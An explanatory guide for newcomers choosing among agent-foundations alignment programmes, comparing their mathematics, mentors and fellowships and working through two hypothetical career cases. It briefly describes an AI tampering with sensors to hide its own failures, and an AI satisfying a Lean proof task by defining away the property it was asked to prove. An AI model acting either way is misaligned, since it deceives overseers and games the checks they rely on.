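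A longer test is to try the research itself. One reader, who had given notice at work and had savings for about three years, proposed to spend eight weeks on alignment, write up his results and apply for a grant. Wentworth thought 12 to 16 weeks more realistic, since getting started would take some of that time. He also advised the reader to write up his reasoning along with his conclusions, because a funder who can follow the reasoning is less likely to reject a good applicant by mistake. Another commenter urged caution about such a big change, because people might not have enough to fall back on if it went wrong. Steve's slower method, which was to do research as an evening hobby until somebody offered to pay him for it, is safer for anyone without three years of savings.

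## Choosing a research programme by its mathematics and its mentors

Courses and seminars let newcomers sample several research programmes, but a mentored project commits them to one for months. The four programmes that beginners encounter most often require different mathematics, and some have far more mentors than others. The table compares them as of early October 2026.

| | Infra-Bayesianism | Updateless decision theory and tiling | Natural abstractions | Eliciting latent knowledge (ARC) |
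|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Functional analysis, graduate probability, learning theory | Proofs, probability, expected utility, some logic | Probability, information theory, diagrams of how variables depend on one another | Strong undergraduate mathematics, especially probability |
| Philosophy | Little at first | A lot | Some | Little at first |
| Proof of readiness | Original theorems, preferably a paper | Reading and writing proofs; knowing the decision theory helps | No fixed test; public writing for a grant, mathematical strength for Iliad | Degree-level mathematics and clear technical communication |
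| Mentors for newcomers | Kosoy, in past summers | Demski, through MATS | None certain; possibly an Iliad mentor | ARC's researchers in Berkeley and a related stream in London, through MATS |
| Typical first project | Turn one of Kosoy's sketches into a rigorous post | Weaken an assumption in a theorem about trust | Find out when a simple system has a natural latent | Estimate a quantity without sampling, or find a counterexample to a proposed method |

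None of the mentors named in the table appears to have an open call for beginners. Kosoy marks her 2025 and 2026 calls as closed in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* and does not seem to have announced one for 2027. MATS closed applications for its January cohort on 6 September. Wentworth is even harder to reach. PIBBSS listed him as a past mentor when it advertised its 2025 summer fellowship, but he does not appear to have offered any places for 2027.

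Iliad (2026) is accepting applications until 19 October for a Fellowship that runs from December to 5 March 2027, though applicants would have to ask whether anyone there supervises agent foundations. AFFINE has scheduled its second seminar for January, according to its Manifund page. MATS has launched a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. Applications are open until 31 October and reopen in March 2027. One of its tracks would suit a recent PhD who wants to move into AI safety instead of taking an ordinary postdoctoral job.

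The London stream is another option for people interested in ARC's questions. Its fellows look for ways to calculate quantities that people usually estimate by random sampling, or for informal explanations of why a mathematical statement is true. According to MATS, fellows try several problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week. The mathematical requirements are the same as ARC's.

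### Mathematical taste

Many mathematicians would choose the programme whose mathematics they like best, and Thomas Larsen nearly did. He writes in MATS's *Thomas Larsen* that without the fellowship he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism on his own, because he liked mathematics and had not formed his own view of which parts of alignment were important. Instead he joined the summer 2022 cohort under Wentworth and the following winter's cohort under Nate Soares of MIRI. He wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety and continued his work at MIRI. He later left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and now works at the AI Futures Project.

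In a testimonial on the website of the programme it praises, Larsen estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. Nobody can check that figure. His story also doesn't show that infra-Bayesianism was a bad subject, since he might have become good at it. But he would have chosen it before he had any opinion on whether it mattered. Once he understood the alternatives, he ended up in work that involves little mathematics of that kind.

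Whether a newcomer likes the mathematics is still useful information. People tend to be better at what they enjoy, and a project in agent foundations can go for months without a result. Someone who dislikes functional analysis is unlikely to last long with Kosoy's reading list, however important they think her agenda is.

### Belief about what matters

Wentworth thinks newcomers should start from the problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that they work on what is easy instead of what might decide whether humanity survives.

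His main explanation is selection. Suppose Alice and Bob both enter the field through a short fellowship or grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems, gets some small results and stays. Now suppose that 100 newcomers start, 50 on a hard problem like Alice's and 50 on an easier one like Bob's, and that after three months 5 of the first group and 40 of the second have results. If funders renew only those 45 grants, eight out of nine of the remaining researchers work on the easier problem, although nobody decided that it was more important.

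Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. In his example, Carol, who also studies latent knowledge, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors to hide its own failures. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees nowhere to begin, so she returns to an easier version and justifies the choice afterwards, for instance by calling it a useful step. In Wentworth's experience, people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc are more likely to see a way to start. He blames this pattern on the university clubs that bring ordinary science undergraduates into the field. However, he has only an undergraduate degree himself and thinks the skills matter more than the certificate.

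The post divided even people who favour theory. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the conference that Wentworth held up as a good example, called it an unfair and uninformed dismissal of a lot of solid work, and worried that it would make theory harder to defend. A later reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he called looking under the streetlight was a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on. Wentworth says at the start of the post that he will take his low opinion of the field for granted, so the post is more useful as an account of how a field could go wrong than as evidence that this field has gone wrong.

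Another reviewer found the post insightful but disagreed that everyone must work backwards from the central problem. This reviewer thought that people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste if these were well developed. Beginners usually have not developed them enough, because research taste comes largely from seeing which ideas fail.

### Weighing taste, belief and mentors

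A newcomer can rule out programmes they don't believe would help, choose among the rest by taste, and decide where to begin based on the availability of mentors. Few beginners could say which of the four programmes is most likely to succeed, since experienced researchers disagree about it. But they can ask how each one's success would make an AI safer, and drop any for which they have no answer they believe. By his own account, Larsen could not at first have given such an answer for infra-Bayesianism.

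If someone's favourite programme has no mentor available, a mentored project in their second choice is probably better than a year working alone. A first project mainly teaches people to tell a good definition from a bad one, and they can use that skill in other programmes later. This advice would be wrong for someone who already has an idea that none of the mentors would let them pursue.

### When a mentor or an organisation changes course

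Several of the field's mentors and organisations have changed direction within a few years. MIRI closed the team that employed most of its theorists after Soares, one of Larsen's two mentors, lost confidence that such work would produce useful results in time. ARC moved from its original problem to studying the structure of neural networks.

A mentor's move to a new employer disrupts a newcomer's work less than a change in what the mentor studies. Demski, whom one MATS profile lists as independent, has had several affiliations but has kept asking when one mind can trust another. A fellow who learned that subject in 2025 could still use the knowledge in working with him today. But a fellow who joined ARC to study the problem of the vault and its cameras would have had to learn a lot of new material to follow ARC's later work.

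Newcomers can limit the damage by first learning the mathematics that several programmes share. All four use probability, and information theory is useful well beyond natural abstractions. Löb's theorem matters greatly for tiling agents but much less for ARC. Finishing something that a stranger can read also helps. If a mentor abandons a large private plan, an unfinished contribution to it is worth little, but an explainer or a small theorem would still show the next mentor or funder what the newcomer can do.

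### Whether mathematical skill is still scarce

AFFINE's organisers think AI is changing which skills a newcomer should build. They expect AI to improve faster at solving well-specified problems than at finding the right question, because solutions to well-specified problems are easier to check and reward. They report that Demski felt able to keep making progress with Anthropic's Claude 4.8 in a way that was new to him. They add, from their own observations, that the later model Fable is much better still at technical mathematics. These are researchers' impressions rather than measurements, and the organisers run a seminar that aims to teach the skill they expect to remain scarce.

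Mathematics suits this kind of training well because a computer can check every step of a proof that an AI writes in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. If the organisers are right, a newcomer shouldn't plan a career around proving statements that somebody else has already made precise.

Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to prove that a certain kind of agent never tampers with its successor. The AI could define the agent so that it has no means of tampering with anything. The proof would be correct and pass every automatic check, but it would not show whether an agent that could tamper with its successor would trust it enough not to.

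Demski and his co-authors were dissatisfied with their own theorem about updateless agents, because such an agent never has to trust a later self that it can't predict. They could see this only because they understood the proof well enough to notice which assumption the result depended on. Someone with good questions but no mathematics would have had to take the theorem at face value. AFFINE's organisers similarly warn that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work that you can't do yourself.

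Recruiters such as Iliad still look for mathematicians. MATS asks for "serious mathematical maturity" in its theory track and a willingness to work on problems where "the right formalization is itself part of the work". Recruiters' criteria may be slow to change, but finding the right formalization is both a mathematical and a philosophical skill, and probably the safest one to build. It includes turning a vague worry into a definition, testing the definition on a small case and finding an example that breaks it. One project MATS suggests for fellows at ARC, looking for counterexamples to proposed algorithms, is good practice for this.

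First projects, such as making someone else's sketch rigorous or writing a clear explainer, are the most exposed to automation. AI may soon do both well, if it doesn't already. They are still worth doing for the understanding they give, but a newcomer who lets a model write the whole thing gets a finished post and learns little. It would be better to attempt the proof first, then ask the model to look for flaws in it.

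AI may also become good at finding questions. Nobody has shown that it never will, and AFFINE's argument depends only on AI acquiring this skill later than the others. Even then, people would have to decide whether to trust the results, which would also require both mathematics and judgement.

### A slow field when time may be short

A newcomer who joined MATS in summer 2027 and received a full year's extension would finish around September 2028 and might then be ready to lead a project. The most direct objection to theory is that this is too late. Gietelink Oldenziel, who favours theoretical work, accepts that in many possible futures it produces results too late or can't produce them at all, while more practical methods succeed.

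Other critics doubt that theory would help even with plenty of time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum post, objects to ARC's mathematical work on the grounds that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition. It concludes that researchers will probably align these systems the same way. This inference is reasonable as long as experimenters can see when something has failed. In the case that troubled Carol, they can't, because the AI controls what the sensors report. Trial and error has worked well at making AI more capable partly because it's easy to see when a model can't write a program.

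There are two arguments for working on theory when time is short. First, Kosoy argues that even successful governance would only provide more time, which somebody has to use. On this view, theorists and campaigners for a slowdown need each other. Gillen, who ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above his own research, could agree. Second, someone who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that practical safety research was valuable, but thought one more person would add more to theory because so few people work on it.

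The choice between theory and experiments depends as much on how useful a person's theoretical work would be relative to their experiments as on how much time is left. Suppose someone thinks their theory would be five times as useful as their experiments if there are at least ten years left, and useless otherwise. Let p be the chance of having ten years. If the experiments are worth 1 either way, the theory is worth 5p, so theory is better when p is above 20%. Someone who thinks their theory would be only twice as useful needs p to be above 50%. This ratio depends heavily on the person. A gifted mathematician who writes poor code might reasonably choose theory even with short timelines, while a good programmer with an average mathematics degree might not.

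Newcomers can hedge by choosing a programme that also offers nearer-term work. Besides his main research, Demski tries to guess what practical advice would follow from a finished theory of trust, and uses the guesses to suggest experiments on systems like today's. According to MATS, he calls this work more speculative but nearer-term. ARC's researchers can test their estimates on networks now. Infra-Bayesianism has less to offer in the next two years, so people who choose it should expect either a longer wait or a successful slowdown in AI development.

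These arguments matter most before someone gives up a job or a degree. A few weeks of evenings cost little whatever the timelines.

### A mathematics PhD student

Nadia, a hypothetical third-year PhD student in probability, has one preprint and no knowledge of alignment. Her original theorems meet Kosoy's requirement, and she easily meets ARC's. She could learn the mathematics of natural abstractions quickly, but might not find a mentor. She has never studied decision theory and doesn't particularly want to, so she sets tiling aside.

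Nadia could test the other two programmes with 24 hours of study. *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*, by Gergely and Kōshin, advertised a course that ran four hours a week for six weeks. The course was for people with the skills of a mathematics major and covered the early part of the path to infra-Bayesianism, including bandits and the theory of what a learner can learn from data. It is over, but she can follow the same timetable on her own.

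In the first three weeks she reads Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism and tries to prove each result before opening the post with the proof. She also sets herself a converse to the worst-case rule. Take a die, and a rule that gives a value to every ticket whose payoff depends on the roll, including tickets that can lose money. Suppose that the rule meets three conditions:

- No ticket is worth less than its smallest payoff.
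- Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
- Two tickets together are worth at least the sum of their separate values.

She has to show that every such rule gives the worst-case expected payoff over some credal set. The proof uses a standard theorem about separating convex sets, which she has probably seen before. Whether she then wants to know what happens without the third condition is more informative than whether she can complete the proof.

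In the other three weeks she tries the kind of problem ARC works on. She calculates the average of max(0, x) for a normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1, which is about 1.083, and then approximates the average output of a small two-layer network with random weights. She compares her approximation with a sampled estimate and looks for the cause of any difference.

If she enjoys both equally, ARC is the better place to start, because it has more mentors and she can check within minutes whether an idea works by comparing it with sampling. Infra-Bayesianism is the better choice if she keeps returning to the die problem and can explain why an agent that plans for the worst case would be safer. The Iliad application takes ten minutes and closes before her trial ends, so she can send it now and ask about mentors if Iliad offers her a place. MATS will probably open its summer round in December.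 She stays in her PhD throughout, and the Residency might suit her once she has finished it.

### A philosophy graduate with little proof experience

Owen has a philosophy degree, enjoys decision theory and last wrote a proof in an introductory logic course. He doesn't yet meet Kosoy's or ARC's requirements, and he would be unlikely to get into Iliad. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* lists philosophy among its fields, but the fellowship was aimed at people with PhD-level research experience, and applications have closed.

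Owen's best match is updateless decision theory and trust, where his philosophy is most useful. But Demski's fellows have to work with proofs, so Owen needs to find out whether he can learn to do that and whether he likes it.

He can begin with counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss puzzle in which Omega asks for $100 or pays $10,000. Suppose now that Omega's prediction is correct only with probability a. The policy of paying is worth

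½ × 10,000 × a − ½ × 100 = 5,000a − 50

dollars. A refuser receives money when Omega wrongly predicts that they would pay, so refusing is worth

½ × 10,000 × (1 − a) = 5,000(1 − a)

dollars. Paying is better when 5,000a − 50 is greater than 5,000(1 − a), which happens when a is above 0.505. Omega therefore needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. Owen should derive this without help, then write a page on whether it matters how Omega makes its mistakes. If it judges people only by their nationality, for example, a traveller might doubt that their own policy has any effect on the prediction.

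For the next eight weeks, Owen spends two evenings a week on an introductory textbook on proofs and, if Demski agrees, attends Demski's weekly research group. In April 2025, *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations* invited anyone thinking of joining to hear the members present their work first. In the group, Owen would hear experienced people disagree about definitions, which he could not learn from a textbook.

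At the end he tests whether he can find mistakes in proofs as well as follow them. He asks a language model for five short proofs about agents and trust, some with one planted mistake, and looks for the mistakes before he sees the answers. A friend who knows mathematics should check the answers too, because the model may also have made accidental mistakes. If he does much better than at the start and wants to continue, he could apply for AFFINE's January seminar when it opens, then study mathematics part-time for the following year before he approaches Demski for a fellowship.

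If Owen finds the proofs miserable, he can still use his philosophy in AI safety. The multi-agent stream at MATS has no required qualifications. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* stream is another possibility, and it gives fellows one or two hours of one-on-one time with their mentor each week. Much of the work there is building datasets that require careful conceptual reasoning, or testing ways to train models to reason better about questions without clear answers. Owen would prove few theorems there and would spend his time judging arguments, as he was trained to do.
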